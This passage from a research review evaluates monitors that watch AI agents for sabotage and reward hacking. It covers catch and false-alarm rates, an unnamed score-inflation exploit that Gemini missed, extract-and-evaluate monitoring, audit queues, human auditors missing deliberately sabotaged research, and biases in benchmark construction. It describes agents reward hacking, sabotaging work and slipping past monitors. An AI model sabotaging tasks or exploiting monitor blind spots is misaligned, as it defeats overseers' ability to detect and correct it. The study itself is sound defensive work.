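| v5, without notes | 11 of 14 | 3 of 35 | 0.86 | 2.0 |
| v3, without notes | 10 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0.87 | 2.3 |

Kezendirane chose the first row as the main test before he ran the study. Gemini met his criterion on that test, which the 8B monitor had not. With the same prompt, Gemini caught every exploit attempt that the 8B monitor caught, plus five more, and flagged one more honest failure. The 8B monitor's implied $d'$ was about 1.7 with v5 and 1.1 with v3.

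The size of the improvement is uncertain because there were only 14 exploit attempts. Gemini's AUROC has a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.93, which overlaps the 8B monitor's interval of 0.53 to 0.77. Comparing the monitors run by run gives slightly stronger evidence of a difference. All five of their disagreements favoured the same monitor, which would happen about one time in 16 if both were equally likely to catch an exploit.

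It is also unclear why Gemini did better. It may have understood the work it was judging, since it completed 9 of 10 ordinary versions of the task while the 8B model completed 2. But the models also differ in size, architecture and training data, and Gemini was the only frontier model in the study.

The notes made Gemini catch fewer exploits, even though they nearly gave away the answer. They reduced the number of honest failures it flagged from three to one with v5 but didn't change it with v3. The 8B monitor, by contrast, had raised more false alarms with the notes. Kezendirane's results don't support the idea that more evidence, even if correct, always helps a monitor.

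### An exploit that no prompt described

Gemini did much worse on a way of inflating the score that neither prompt named. Kezendirane scripted five runs in which the agent inflated its score this way, and Gemini flagged none of them with either prompt, with or without the notes. In 16 of its 20 judgements, Gemini accurately described the extra work the agent had done to raise its score but classed the run as an incomplete task.

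Gemini flagged nothing under v3, which was consistent with v3's narrow definition of manipulation. It also flagged nothing under v5, even though v5's broader definition covers this exploit. A lower threshold would probably not have helped, because none of Gemini's scores was above 0.10.

Kezendirane repeated the test with 25 new runs of the exploit and 25 honest runs that left the same number of orders unfinished. Gemini again flagged none of the exploits. With v5 and no notes, it flagged 7 of the honest runs (28%), which is worse than flagging at random. Its low false-alarm rate in the main test didn't hold here either.

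Without the notes, the 8B monitor flagged all 25 exploits and none of the honest runs. But every explanation gave the same wrong reason, that the agent had removed required orders. An auditor who checked would find all the orders in place and might dismiss a correct flag as a false alarm. With the notes, the monitor also flagged 15 of the 25 honest runs.

All the exploit runs followed one script, so they are evidence about only one unfamiliar exploit. Still, Gemini's better separation on known exploits did not carry over to this one, and the weaker monitor caught it for the wrong reason.

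### Rules for known behaviour

Kezendirane also wrote a simple program that checks the agent's log for the two known exploits. It caught all 14 attempts and flagged one of the 35 honest failures, with an AUROC of 0.98. That beat every language model in the study, but the comparison favors the program because it uses essentially the same two conditions that define an exploit attempt in the labels, so he treats it as a reference point.

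Such a rule raises few false alarms because it tests for a specific event, so sloppy work and odd-looking retries don't trigger it. But a rule can only detect events that its author thought of. Kezendirane's program flagged none of the runs with the unfamiliar exploit.

Broader rules catch more kinds of misbehaviour, but they also match more honest work. *FrogNano* (2026), a report on training a small coding agent, describes rules for finding possible reward hacking in commands, code changes and claims of success. The rules flagged 546 of 2,499 transcripts, and a language model then judged that 31 of those contained hacking, a precision of 5.7%. If the rules missed no hacking, they flagged about 21% of honest transcripts. The honest actions they matched included ordinary debugging and new tests.

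Xu found the same trade-off when monitors compared two runs of a request. Comparing only the value the customer had asked for flagged 0.9% of clean cases and caught nearly every leak in that value, but it caught only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the answer. A broader comparison caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but flagged 75.7% of the clean cases.

Rules can use evidence that is missing from the transcript. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records events on the computers running an agent test, such as which files reach the scoring program. The system identified reward hacking with 96% accuracy, compared with 36% for a detector that read only transcripts. Its records help distinguish an agent that used a flaw in a task from one that earned the same score without using it. But 69% of the human-labelled runs contained reward hacking, so these accuracy figures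 don't show how often the system would flag honest agents in ordinary use.

A small statistical model trained on labelled transcripts can also catch more than a language model with fewer false alarms. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested ways to detect agents that wrongly claim to have completed a task. When each method flagged 10% of all transcripts, a small trained detector found 72% of the false claims, while the best language model found 13%. Half of the detector's flags were false alarms. These figures give a false-alarm rate of about 5% for the detector and about 10% for the language model. But many false claims are honest mistakes, so a team looking for sabotage would count some of the detector's correct flags as false alarms too.

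### Passing on only the suspicious passages

Aether, a research group, found that monitors often quoted incriminating passages from an agent's reasoning and then rated the agent as barely suspicious. The agents in the study solved short Python problems while pursuing a hidden side task.

Aether therefore split the job into two steps, in a method called extract-and-evaluate monitoring. One model reads the agent's reasoning and code and selects at least five quotes. A second model sees only the coding problem and those quotes, and gives the suspicion score. Both steps used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, on transcripts that other researchers had already used to test monitors.

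With the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate on honest runs, the new method caught 12.0 percentage points more than the best earlier monitor. It did 18.2 points better on subtle side tasks and 0.3 points worse on the other tasks. A monitor that read only the agent's code caught the subtle side tasks less than half the time. Aether first reported an overall gain of 23.7 points, but corrected it after finding a bug in its code.

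The gain came from a second model that judged the quotes without seeing the rest of the agent's reasoning. The quotes alone don't explain it, since the original monitor already had to provide them. Asking that monitor for the quotes before the score made no significant difference.

A follow-up by the group tested monitors in three environments and found that they often did better with less of the transcript. It compared four kinds of monitor, which saw the agent's actions, its reasoning, both in full, or passages extracted from both. The last kind, called extract-and-evaluate, scored highest in seven of eight combinations of model and environment, and the monitor with the full transcript scored highest in the other. The scores used a version of AUROC that gives more weight to low false-alarm rates.

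The largest gain came on the short coding problems with GPT-4.1-mini as the monitor. Extracting passages before scoring them raised the catch rate by 16.8 points over the next-best method, again at a 1% false-alarm rate. When the larger GPT-4.1 did the scoring, the gain was 31.5 points. Using the larger model this way costs relatively little, because it reads only the extracts.

The group's reading of individual transcripts suggests a reason for the effect. Agents often discussed the side task so openly that the monitor treated it as part of the user's request, even though the monitor was also given the request. The second model received fewer of the agent's justifications, so it more easily detected that the side task didn't match the request. Sometimes the first model made the same mistake and left out the most suspicious passages, which the second model could not recover. This happened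 relatively often in SHADE-Arena, where the runs are longer.

Cutting information indiscriminately doesn't work. In five of the eight combinations, the monitor that saw only actions was the worst of the four. *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a collection of agent runs with reward hacking, reports results for GPT-5.4, a much newer monitor. Removing the agent's commentary from the hacking runs lowered even this monitor's catch rate from 82% to 44% at a 5% false-alarm rate.

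The true effect of removing the commentary could be smaller or larger than that. The average score of the 2,352 honest runs was identical in every condition, so the researchers apparently removed the commentary only from the hacking runs. A monitor in real use would have to judge honest runs without commentary too. In *Control OSWorld*, removing the agent's explanations doubled the average score of honest runs. If the same happened here, the threshold would have to rise and the catch rate would fall below 44%. If the honest scores fell instead, the monitor would regain some of the lost catches.

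### Hints from program analysis

The two-stage monitors that Ben-Levi and colleagues tested also extract passages before scoring them. The main experiment in *Back to Basics* added hints produced by ordinary software tools. One tool links distant steps, for example when an agent writes a file and runs it much later. Another uses standard security scanners to mark sensitive events, such as changes to firewall settings or the appearance of passwords and keys.

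The remaining tool compares what the agent did with what the user asked for. A language model reads only the task and lists the operations the task allows, and a program then marks any effect the list doesn't cover. If the task calls for a particular firewall change, the list should include it, which gives the monitor a reason not to flag an honest agent for making that change.

Ben-Levi and colleagues tested the hints on six relatively weak monitors and 1,037 attack transcripts, setting each threshold to flag 5% of 620 benign transcripts. Hints raised the AUROC of all six monitors, by up to 0.21 for the weakest and up to 0.07 for the stronger ones. At the 5% false-alarm rate, five of the six caught the most attacks with hints. The gains were as large as 19 percentage points for the weakest monitors and 8 points for somewhat stronger ones. Qwen3.6-Flash did especially well but caught only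 51.8% of the attacks.

The hints increased the text that the monitors had to read by 16% to 19%. They also made the first stage, extraction, more likely to select the step containing the attack, with GPT-4.1-mini's rate rising from 67% to 91%. Most of the remaining errors therefore occur in scoring, where a better model helps most. In a smaller test with hints, replacing GPT-4.1-mini with Qwen3.6-Flash in the scoring stage alone raised the catch rate from 18% to 46%, while replacing it in the extraction stage alone raised it to 31%. Averaging five scores from the same evaluator also raised Qwen's catch rate from 51% to 60%.

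These results show that hints can improve separation, but a 5% false-alarm rate is too high for many uses, and the published results don't include catch rates at false-alarm rates of 1% or 0.1%. The bell-curve model can roughly estimate how a monitor whose catch rate rises from 44% to 52% at a 5% false-alarm rate might perform at those lower rates.

| False-alarm rate | Catch rate before | Catch rate after | Gain |
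|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44% | 52% | 8 points |
| 1% | 20% | 26% | 6 points |
| 0.1% | 5.5% | 8.1% | 2.6 points |

Under this model, the gain shrinks but doesn't disappear, and the monitor misses nearly all attacks at the strictest threshold. But the model predicts the largest gains where the catch rate is near 50%, so a monitor that starts with a high catch rate can gain more at a stricter threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports such a case with monitors that read an agent's internal activity as well as its visible behaviour. On one test set, the extra information raised the catch rate by 26 points under a 5% limit on false alarms but by only 8 points under a 10% limit, and the interval for the smaller gain includes zero.

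The bell-curve prediction could fail if hints raise the scores of a few honest transcripts. Honest administrators also change firewall settings and handle passwords, and a handful of runs with many such actions could determine the threshold at a 1% false-alarm rate. Ben-Levi and colleagues' smaller tests show that AUROC can't rule this out. Removing the hints from one of the two stages lowered GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC from 0.68 to 0.59, yet its catch rate at a 5% false-alarm rate rose from 18% to 23%. That test had only 200 benign transcripts, so the rise could be chance.

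Researchers would need more benign transcripts to settle the question. On 620 transcripts, a 5% false-alarm rate allows 31 false alarms and a 1% rate allows 6, so the individual scores could give at least a rough answer at 1%. A 0.1% rate allows less than one. Even if a monitor flagged none of the 620, its true false-alarm rate could be almost 0.5%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, researchers would need about 3,000 benign transcripts with no false alarms. Ben-Levi and colleagues judge that, at very low false-alarm rates, weak monitors with hints still aren't effective enough against especially clever attacks.

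## What do false alarms cost when people can audit only a few transcripts?

When nearly all agents do honest work, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if its false-alarm rate is low. The share of real cases among the alarms auditors review depends on how common misbehavior is, how often the monitor catches it, and how often it flags honest work.

### From false-alarm rate to precision

Suppose a monitor reads $N$ transcripts, and a share $p$ of them contain misbehaviour. It catches a share $t$ of the misbehaving transcripts and flags a share $f$ of the benign ones. Its flags then cover $ptN$ misbehaving transcripts and $(1-p)fN$ benign ones. Precision is the misbehaving share of all flags, and $N$ cancels out:

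$$\text{precision} = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f} .$$

For the invented counts used earlier, with a prevalence of 1%, a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, this again gives 29%. Dividing the misbehaving flags by the benign ones gives the same result as odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{t}{f} .$$

A flag multiplies the odds that a transcript contains misbehaviour by $t/f$, which is 40 in this example, so the odds rise from 1:99 to 40:99. $t$, $f$ and the prevalence must all refer to the same unit, because combining a false-alarm rate per action with a prevalence per transcript gives a meaningless precision.

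Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to software that detects computer break-ins. He imagined a small site that writes a million log records a day and has two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so prevalence is 20 in a million. A detector that catches all 20 and flags one harmless record in 100,000 raises about 10 false alarms a day, for a precision of 66%. If it flags one harmless record in 1,000, precision drops to about 2%.

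The catch rate affects precision much less than the false-alarm rate does. At the stricter false-alarm rate, a detector that catches only 70% of the intrusive records still has a precision of 58%. This is because raising the catch rate from 70% to 100% multiplies the ratio $t/f$ by only 1.4, while cutting the false-alarm rate a hundredfold multiplies it by 100.

The base-rate fallacy is judging a test result by the test's accuracy while forgetting how rare the condition is. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, complained that the field still lacked a clear idea of what counts as a low false-alarm rate.

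Real alarm queues can be even worse than Axelsson's example. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites measurements from a security centre that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% corresponded to true attacks. Another 49% correctly matched a rule, but the activity had a legitimate business reason. The billing agent's deleted lock file would belong in that group, since the agent did delete a file and had a good reason to.

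### One hundred audits

In a hypothetical queue of 10,000 transcripts, 10 contain sabotage, and a team can audit 100. This example assumes that the auditors pick flagged transcripts at random and always recognise sabotage. The team can use either Kimi K3 or GPT-5.6 Luna as its monitor, with the catch and false-alarm rates that Kucukkurt and Elasky measured.

Kimi catches 85.8% of sabotaged transcripts and flags 2.4% of honest ones. On average, that is 8.6 sabotaged transcripts and 240 honest ones, about 248 in all. Luna catches 92.5% of sabotaged transcripts and flags 31.5% of honest ones, which averages 9.3 sabotaged transcripts and 3,147 honest ones, about 3,156 in all.

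| | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 248 | 3,156 |
| Sabotaged transcripts among the alarms | 8.6 | 9.3 |
| Precision | 3.5% | 0.3% |
| Sabotaged transcripts audited, random order | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| Sabotaged transcripts audited, highest scores first (predicted) | 7.6 | 3.4 |

If the team audits flagged transcripts in random order, it would read an average of 3.5 of the ten sabotaged ones with Kimi and 0.3 with Luna. It would find at least one in about 99% of batches with Kimi, but in only roughly a quarter of batches with Luna. Without a monitor, 100 randomly chosen transcripts would include 0.1 sabotaged ones on average. Using Luna would therefore find only about three times as many as choosing at random, even though Luna flags more than nine of the ten.

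Halving false alarms would help this team more than catching the remaining sabotage. If Kimi caught all ten sabotaged transcripts at its present false-alarm rate, 100 random audits would include 4.0 of them. If it instead kept its present catch rate and raised half as many false alarms, the audits would include 6.7.

The team could also do more audits. At 15 minutes each, checking all of Kimi's alarms would take about 62 hours, and checking all of Luna's nearly 790. For a team with 25 hours of auditing time, 62 hours is a realistic request, but 790 probably isn't.

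### Highest scores first

Auditing flagged transcripts at random ignores the suspicion scores. If the team instead audits the 100 transcripts with the highest scores, the effect is the same as raising the threshold until only 100 are flagged. That corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

The bell-curve model predicts that the top 100 transcripts would include 7.6 sabotaged ones with Kimi and 3.4 with Luna. Luna gains the most from ranking because its published threshold was so low, and ranking doesn't use a threshold. Kimi remains ahead because it better separates sabotaged transcripts from honest ones.

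Luna's figure again depends heavily on the shape of the curves. If sabotaged transcripts' scores were 1.9 times as spread out as honest ones, Luna's top 100 would include 6.8 sabotaged transcripts. If honest transcripts' scores were 1.5 times as spread out as sabotaged ones, it would include 0.9. Under the same two assumptions, Kimi's top 100 would include 8.1 and 6.9 sabotaged transcripts.

Ranking transcripts by score would help less if many of them tied for the top score. Suppose Luna scored five sabotaged transcripts and 200 honest ones at 100. The team would have to choose among those 205 at random, and its 100 audits would include about 2.4 sabotaged transcripts on average.

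### When true and false alarms get similar scores

Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* that the scores of existing monitors are a poor guide to which alarms are false. They examined 510 alarms from four combinations of a test set and a small safety monitor. Of these, 239 came from safe transcripts, with the share ranging from 39.4% to 57.9% across the combinations. A transcript counts as safe here if the test set labels its behaviour as safe, which isn't quite the same as the agent pursuing only its task.

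The monitors' scores barely separated true alarms from false ones. Yan and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.55, where chance is 0.5. Some drop in AUROC is normal among alarms, because the threshold has already removed the honest transcripts that were easiest to recognise, but the bell-curve model still predicts 0.83 among Luna's alarms. If Luna's scores were only as informative as those of the monitors in this study, the top 100 alarms would include about 0.4 sabotaged transcripts instead of 3.4, hardly more than if the alarms were in random order.

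A team should therefore check how well its scores rank both the alarms alone and all transcripts. The four combinations used small monitors, most with two to four billion parameters, and a more capable model might do better.

The shares of false alarms in the study can't predict what a company would see, because they depend on how common unsafe runs are in the test sets. Yan and colleagues don't report that prevalence. Across the four combinations, there were 271 true alarms and 239 false ones, or 1.13 true alarms for each false one. The odds formula shows how differently one could interpret this ratio:

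| Share of unsafe runs in the test | Implied $t/f$ | Precision at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 10% | 10.2 | 9.3% |

How useful the monitors' flags were depends on how many of the test runs were unsafe. With the same share of false alarms among the flagged runs, the flags were fairly useful if a tenth of all runs were unsafe but carried almost no information if half were.

In a larger test in the same study, false alarms made up 45% of the transcripts that AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B flagged on one test set and 9% on another. For Granite Guardian, the figures were 58% and 26%. The second test set may have contained more unsafe runs, or its safe runs may have been easier to recognise. Calculating a false-alarm rate would also require counting the safe transcripts that the monitors did not flag.

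### Sorting the alarms again

Yan and colleagues propose a second model that reorders the monitor's alarms to put likely false alarms first, without changing the monitor. The team gives this model 40 transcripts that the team has verified as safe and the monitor did not flag, along with a larger set of unlabelled alarms. Machine-learning researchers call this positive-unlabelled learning because all the labelled examples belong to one class, here safe transcripts.

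The monitor accepted the 40 labelled safe transcripts, while the false alarms are safe transcripts it rejected. A model that learned only from the labelled ones might therefore repeat the monitor's mistakes, scoring a transcript as safe only if the monitor would have accepted it.

To avoid this, the method estimates the boundary between transcripts the monitor flags and those it accepts. It moves the representations of the safe examples toward that boundary, so that they look more like false alarms. During training, it also reduces the pressure to give low safety scores to alarms that might be false. It trains three such models and combines their rankings into one. Finally, it adjusts the combined ranking using the alarms' similarity to groups of safe transcripts, the relations among the alarms, and a prediction of how much the three models agree on each alarm.

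With a review budget of 5%, people would examine 27 of the 510 alarms. The table shows how many of those 27 were false. Figures for trained methods are averages over three runs. PULDA was the strongest of the eight earlier methods in the comparison.

| Ordering | False alarms among the first 27 |
|---|---|
| Random order (expected) | 12.6 |
| Monitor's own score | 12.0 |
| PULDA | 17.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, judging each alarm again | 18.0 |
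| Full method | 22.7 |

The full method found a third more false alarms than PULDA. On the larger test, 638 of the 4,054 alarms were false. The method's first 5% included 94 of these, compared with 66 for PULDA and 34 for the monitors' scores, so the gain doesn't depend on a single small sample. But the only language model in the comparison was small and had no special training, so a stronger model that reread each alarm might also do well.

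This ordering is useful to someone who wants to find false alarms, for example to learn why the monitor raises them or to collect honest transcripts for retraining. A team that wants to find sabotage with 100 audits would need to reverse the list, but the study doesn't report how many true alarms were in the last 5%. The average AUROC over the whole list was 0.62 in the main test, which is modest whichever end the team starts from.

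It would be a mistake to use the ordering to dismiss alarms unread. In the larger test, more than half of the roughly 200 alarms ranked most likely to be false were genuine. Yan and colleagues leave every alarm in force and use the order only to set priorities.

### How well people recognise sabotage

The audit queue above assumed perfect auditors. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, Redwood Research, 2026) found that real auditors can do about as well as guessing.

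One researcher carried out ten AI safety projects from scratch, each as an honest best effort. He then repeated nine of them, three of them twice, aiming each time to reach a wrong main conclusion. This produced 10 benign and 12 sabotaged research records. The benign projects could still contain bugs and questionable choices, and auditors had instructions not to count messy work or reasonable errors as sabotage.

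Twenty-five people performed 104 audits, spending 90 minutes of active work on each. They had the final report, the code, logs of commands and file changes, and two audits written by Claude Opus 4.8. They could use AI assistants and rerun experiments with no limit on computing costs. At the end of each audit, the auditor gave a credence, their estimated probability that someone had sabotaged the project.

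The AUROC was 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.77, which includes chance (0.5). The next table shows how many records the auditors flagged at four credence thresholds, and the precision the formula gives if 1% of projects are sabotaged.

| Credence threshold | Sabotaged assignments flagged | Benign assignments flagged | Precision at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45 of 55 | 36 of 49 | 1.1% |
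| 50% | 30 of 55 | 17 of 49 | 1.6% |
| 54% | 28 of 55 | 15 of 49 | 1.7% |
| 70% | 12 of 55 | 10 of 49 | 1.1% |

At the 50% threshold, auditing 10,000 such projects would produce about 55 correct flags and 3,435 false ones. Only 1.6% of flagged projects would be sabotaged, compared with 1% of all projects, so a flag adds very little information. A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem, because at 70% auditors were nearly as likely to flag a benign project as a sabotaged one.

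Even when auditors correctly suspected sabotage, they usually couldn't explain it correctly. In 155 chances to identify a specific act of sabotage, they fully identified it 27 times, partly identified it 14 times and missed it 114 times. An unexplained suspicion is hard for a company to act on because it doesn't show what needs to be repaired.

Auditors who make errors like these would raise false alarms of their own. Suppose the team audits 100 of Kimi's alarms in random order, of which 3.5 are sabotaged, and the auditors have the error rates from the 50% threshold. They would recognise 1.9 of the sabotaged transcripts and wrongly accuse about 33 honest agents, so only about 5% of the agents they accused would be guilty.

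Real auditors could do better or worse than that. The people in this experiment were not reviewing a monitor's alarms, so the benign records had not been selected for looking suspicious, and a real queue could be harder. On the other hand, a monitor's explanation could direct an auditor to one suspicious command, as with the billing agent. Checking a deleted file is also much easier than deciding whether an experiment was flawed on purpose. All the sabotage came from one expert who already knew the honest result, so the results may not represent what AI agents would do.

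The auditors were also told in their instructions that the odds of sabotage were even. Someone who knew that only 1% of projects were sabotaged should be far more cautious about flagging one. By Bayes' rule, evidence that justifies 70% confidence in sabotage at even odds justifies only about 2.3% when 1% of projects are sabotaged. Shenoy and colleagues present the 1.6% precision as an illustration because auditors might flag fewer projects if they expected sabotage to be rare.

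### AI auditors and shorter audits

Shenoy and colleagues gave the same records to nine AI models, which could not run experiments, and highlighted three of them. The table compares those three with the humans. The last column is the bell-curve model's estimate of the catch rate at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Auditor | AUROC | Sabotage fully identified | Implied catch rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
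| Humans with AI help | 0.59 | 17% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.65 | 27% | 4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.73 | 32% | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.74 | 26% | 8% |

The best models probably identified more sabotage than the humans did, but the 95% intervals for all the differences include zero. The humans also had help from AI. They started from two AI audits and could use only models released by June 2026, which excluded Astra and Fable 5.1.

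None of these auditors could clear a long queue alone. Even with Astra's AUROC, a threshold that kept false alarms to 1% would miss more than 90% of sabotaged projects.

In the same study, three separate 30-minute audits of the same record together earned 39.0% of the possible credit for identifying the most important acts of sabotage, compared with 25.2% for one 90-minute audit. The 39.0% figure counts the best answer from any of the three auditors, so achieving it in practice would require someone who can tell which answer is right. The auditors' own confidence was not much help, because its median was 30% for correct suggestions and 20% for the others.

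For a team with a long queue, it may be more relevant to compare auditing one transcript for 90 minutes with auditing three for 30 minutes each. After 30 minutes, the auditors' AUROC was only 0.51, so in this experiment the shorter audits would have been close to useless for deciding which projects were sabotaged. The improvement from 0.51 to 0.59 is uncertain. Simple cases like the billing agent's need much less time, so making every audit the same length would probably waste time.

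### When almost every alarm is false

Long runs of false alarms may also make people look less carefully. Axelsson believed that a security officer would soon learn to ignore all alarms if precision was low, even when there were few enough to investigate, but he had no experiment to support this opinion. *Cry Wolf* (2020), which describes a platform for experiments with security analysts, cites earlier research in which rare true events and frequent false alarms both reduced human operators' performance. It also notes that few researchers had run quantitative experiments on security analysts' performance.

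Some of this change could be deliberate. A reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should raise their threshold for evidence when sabotage is rare, and will then miss more of it. Better incentives or instructions could lower that threshold again. A reviewer who has stopped reading closely has instead become worse at separating sabotage from honest work. An experiment would have to count false accusations as well as misses to tell these two causes apart.

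In Anthropic's test of permission requests in Claude Code, only 14% of the testers blocked the one dangerous command they saw. They had little reason to expect danger. But the test had no comparison group that saw dangerous commands more often, so haste or a lack of expertise could also explain the result.

True alarms have been much more common in experiments with intrusion alarms than they would be in an audit queue. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) gave one group of participants 50% false alarms and another group 86%. Even in the second group, one alarm in seven was true, compared with one in 29 in Kimi's queue and one in 341 in Luna's.

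Reviewers might not respond to such a queue by ignoring alarms. In *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, Roden, Layman and colleagues (2019) link the labelling of false alarms as true ones to an industry habit of putting sensitivity ahead of precision. They also suggest that analysts grow comfortable with many false alarms because these show them what normal activity looks like and make abnormal activity stand out. This view rests partly on personal experience. If it is right, false alarms could mainly lead to wrong accusations and wasted time, with fewer missed attacks than Axelsson feared.

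No one appears to have tested either view on people who review agent transcripts all day. A company could start by adding transcripts with known sabotage to its auditors' normal queue and counting how many they recognise. Those transcripts would use up part of the audit budget, and auditors who know about them might look more carefully than usual.

Replacing reviewers who leave or burn out may also be difficult. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that 71% of professionals in security operations centres experience burnout. They argue that reviewing an agent's work takes knowledge of the field as well as skill at sorting alerts. A bank's reviewer, for example, may have to decide whether an agent's treatment of a client was defensible or discriminatory.

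### Exclusions that outlast the problem

People who are tired of a false alarm can also change the monitor to stop raising it. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied nine years of changes to a public collection of security rules. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers often add an exclusion, which tells the rule not to fire in particular circumstances. For the billing agent, an equivalent exclusion would tell the monitor never to flag the deletion of lock files.

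Each exclusion may be sensible when someone adds it, but few people go back to remove one. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran estimate that 86.7% remain in force after three years. In a hand-checked sample, about 17% of the changes their method identified weren't exclusion changes, but errors of that size couldn't explain the gap between additions and removals.

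An exclusion that covers only harmless work reduces false alarms without affecting the catch rate. But if misbehaviour can also fit its description, the monitor will miss that misbehaviour however suspicious the rest of the transcript looks. Maintainers don't seem to consider this risk when deciding which exclusions to keep, because exclusions lasted just as long in rules that were the collection's only protection against a particular kind of attack as in rules backed up by others.

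## Which honest transcripts should a monitor be tested on?

A monitor's false-alarm rate depends on the benign transcripts it is tested on as well as on the monitor itself. Kimi K3's alarm queue contained about 240 false alarms because Kimi had flagged 2.4% of the benign transcripts in one test set. At the same threshold, it might flag 1% or 10% of a different set.

Suppose a monitor flags 0.5% of routine honest runs and 20% of those in which the agent has to repair something, as the billing agent did. If repairs make up 2% of the benign transcripts, the overall false-alarm rate is 0.9%. If they make up 20%, it is 4.4%. In general, if a share $w_k$ of the benign transcripts is of kind $k$, and the monitor flags a share $f_k$ of that kind, then

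$$\text{false-alarm rate} = \sum_k w_k f_k .$$

Tidy transcripts also inflate the catch rate when researchers use them to set the threshold. For example, a monitor with a $d'$ of 2 catches 64% of sabotage at a 5% false-alarm rate. Suppose honest transcripts in real use score 0.5 standard deviations higher on average than those in the test. At the same threshold, the monitor would flag nearly 13% of them. Raising the threshold to bring false alarms back to 5% would lower the catch rate to 44%.

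### The healthiest of the healthy

Medical researchers call this problem spectrum bias. It often arises when they recruit people with a confirmed disease from one population and people without it from another, which Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, call a two-gate design. They used this design to study hearing tests for children starting school because hearing impairment was too rare for them to use another. Sabotage is also rare, so researchers who test monitors usually instruct some agents to misbehave and give others only ordinary work.

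In two-gate studies, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, the patients tend to be "the sickest of the sick" and the controls the "healthiest of the healthy". It cites a review by Lijmer and colleagues of 184 studies, in which two-gate designs overestimated test performance about threefold compared with studies that followed a single population. If performance here means the diagnostic odds ratio (the odds of a positive result in ill people divided by the odds in healthy people), an error of that size could make a 6% false-alarm rate look like 2%.

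A one-gate study recruits everyone with the same symptom and then finds out who is ill. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Liquid Biomarkers for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis of Endometrial Cancer*, a review that warns about healthy control groups, gives the example of patients with bleeding after menopause. To test a monitor this way, researchers could collect every run in which an agent deleted a file its task didn't mention, then find out which agents had misbehaved.

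Using clearly healthy controls doesn't always make a test look more accurate than it is. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* reviewed a test that looks for the DNA of the tuberculosis bacterium. Excluding the four studies that had recruited controls with no suspected disease made little difference, and the other five still had a combined false-alarm rate of 1%, probably because other back diseases don't put tuberculosis DNA in the sample. Similarly, if a monitor checks for one specific event, such as a change to the scoring file, its measured false-alarm rate should depend less on the choice of honest transcripts than if it reacts to anything unusual.

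### Matching honest runs to attacks

Benign transcripts can also differ from attacks in ways unrelated to sabotage. Kucukkurt and Elasky tried to remove such differences from MonitoringBenchHonest, a set of 550 honest runs they released in September 2026. It supplements MonitoringBench, which contains 2,644 successful attacks.

They chose 550 of those attacks and had the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, do the same 116 tasks honestly. They also matched how often each task appears among the attacks and the honest runs. If a task accounted for ten attacks and only one honest run, a monitor trained on the set could learn to treat the task itself as evidence of sabotage.

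Even with the model and task matched, the agent's shell calls used an argument named "command" in every honest run and "cmd" in every attack. The two names have the same effect, but a monitor that learned the difference would have an AUROC of 1 without using any evidence of sabotage. Kucukkurt and Elasky changed the honest runs to use "cmd". They also removed the final submission step from all transcripts, because every honest run had one but only 78% of attacks did.

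Some differences remain, as the averages per run show.

| | Honest runs | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 24.4 | 27.0 |
| Shell calls | 17.7 | 21.8 |
| Text-editor calls | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| Python calls | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Characters | about 31,200 | about 27,500 |

Attacks take more steps than honest runs, perhaps because the attacking agent has two tasks to complete. They still contain less text, partly because MonitoringBench edited out redundant steps. The honest agents also used the text editor more often, and each call returns about 4,000 characters.

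A monitor could use even a small difference, such as the number of Python calls, to tell attacks from honest runs. If no run contained more than one Python call, 66% of honest runs and 96% of attacks would contain none, and a monitor that flagged every transcript without one would have an AUROC of 0.65. A monitor fine-tuned on this set might learn such a rule. A prompted monitor couldn't learn it from the set, but it might already react to other differences, such as length.

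Transcript length could make the monitors look worse than they are. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, found that standard monitors gave benign transcripts higher suspicion scores than malicious ones when the transcripts exceeded 30,000 tokens. They used artificially lengthened runs of a single bank-transfer task, so the effect may not hold for other transcripts. But if more text makes a monitor more suspicious, the longer honest runs in MonitoringBenchHonest will raise the monitor's false-alarm rate.

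One could measure the remaining shortcuts by training a simple program on only the transcripts' lengths and tool counts. If its AUROC were well above 0.5, a monitor could do well on the set using those features alone. Kucukkurt and Elasky don't report such a test.

### Twelve runs that left the test

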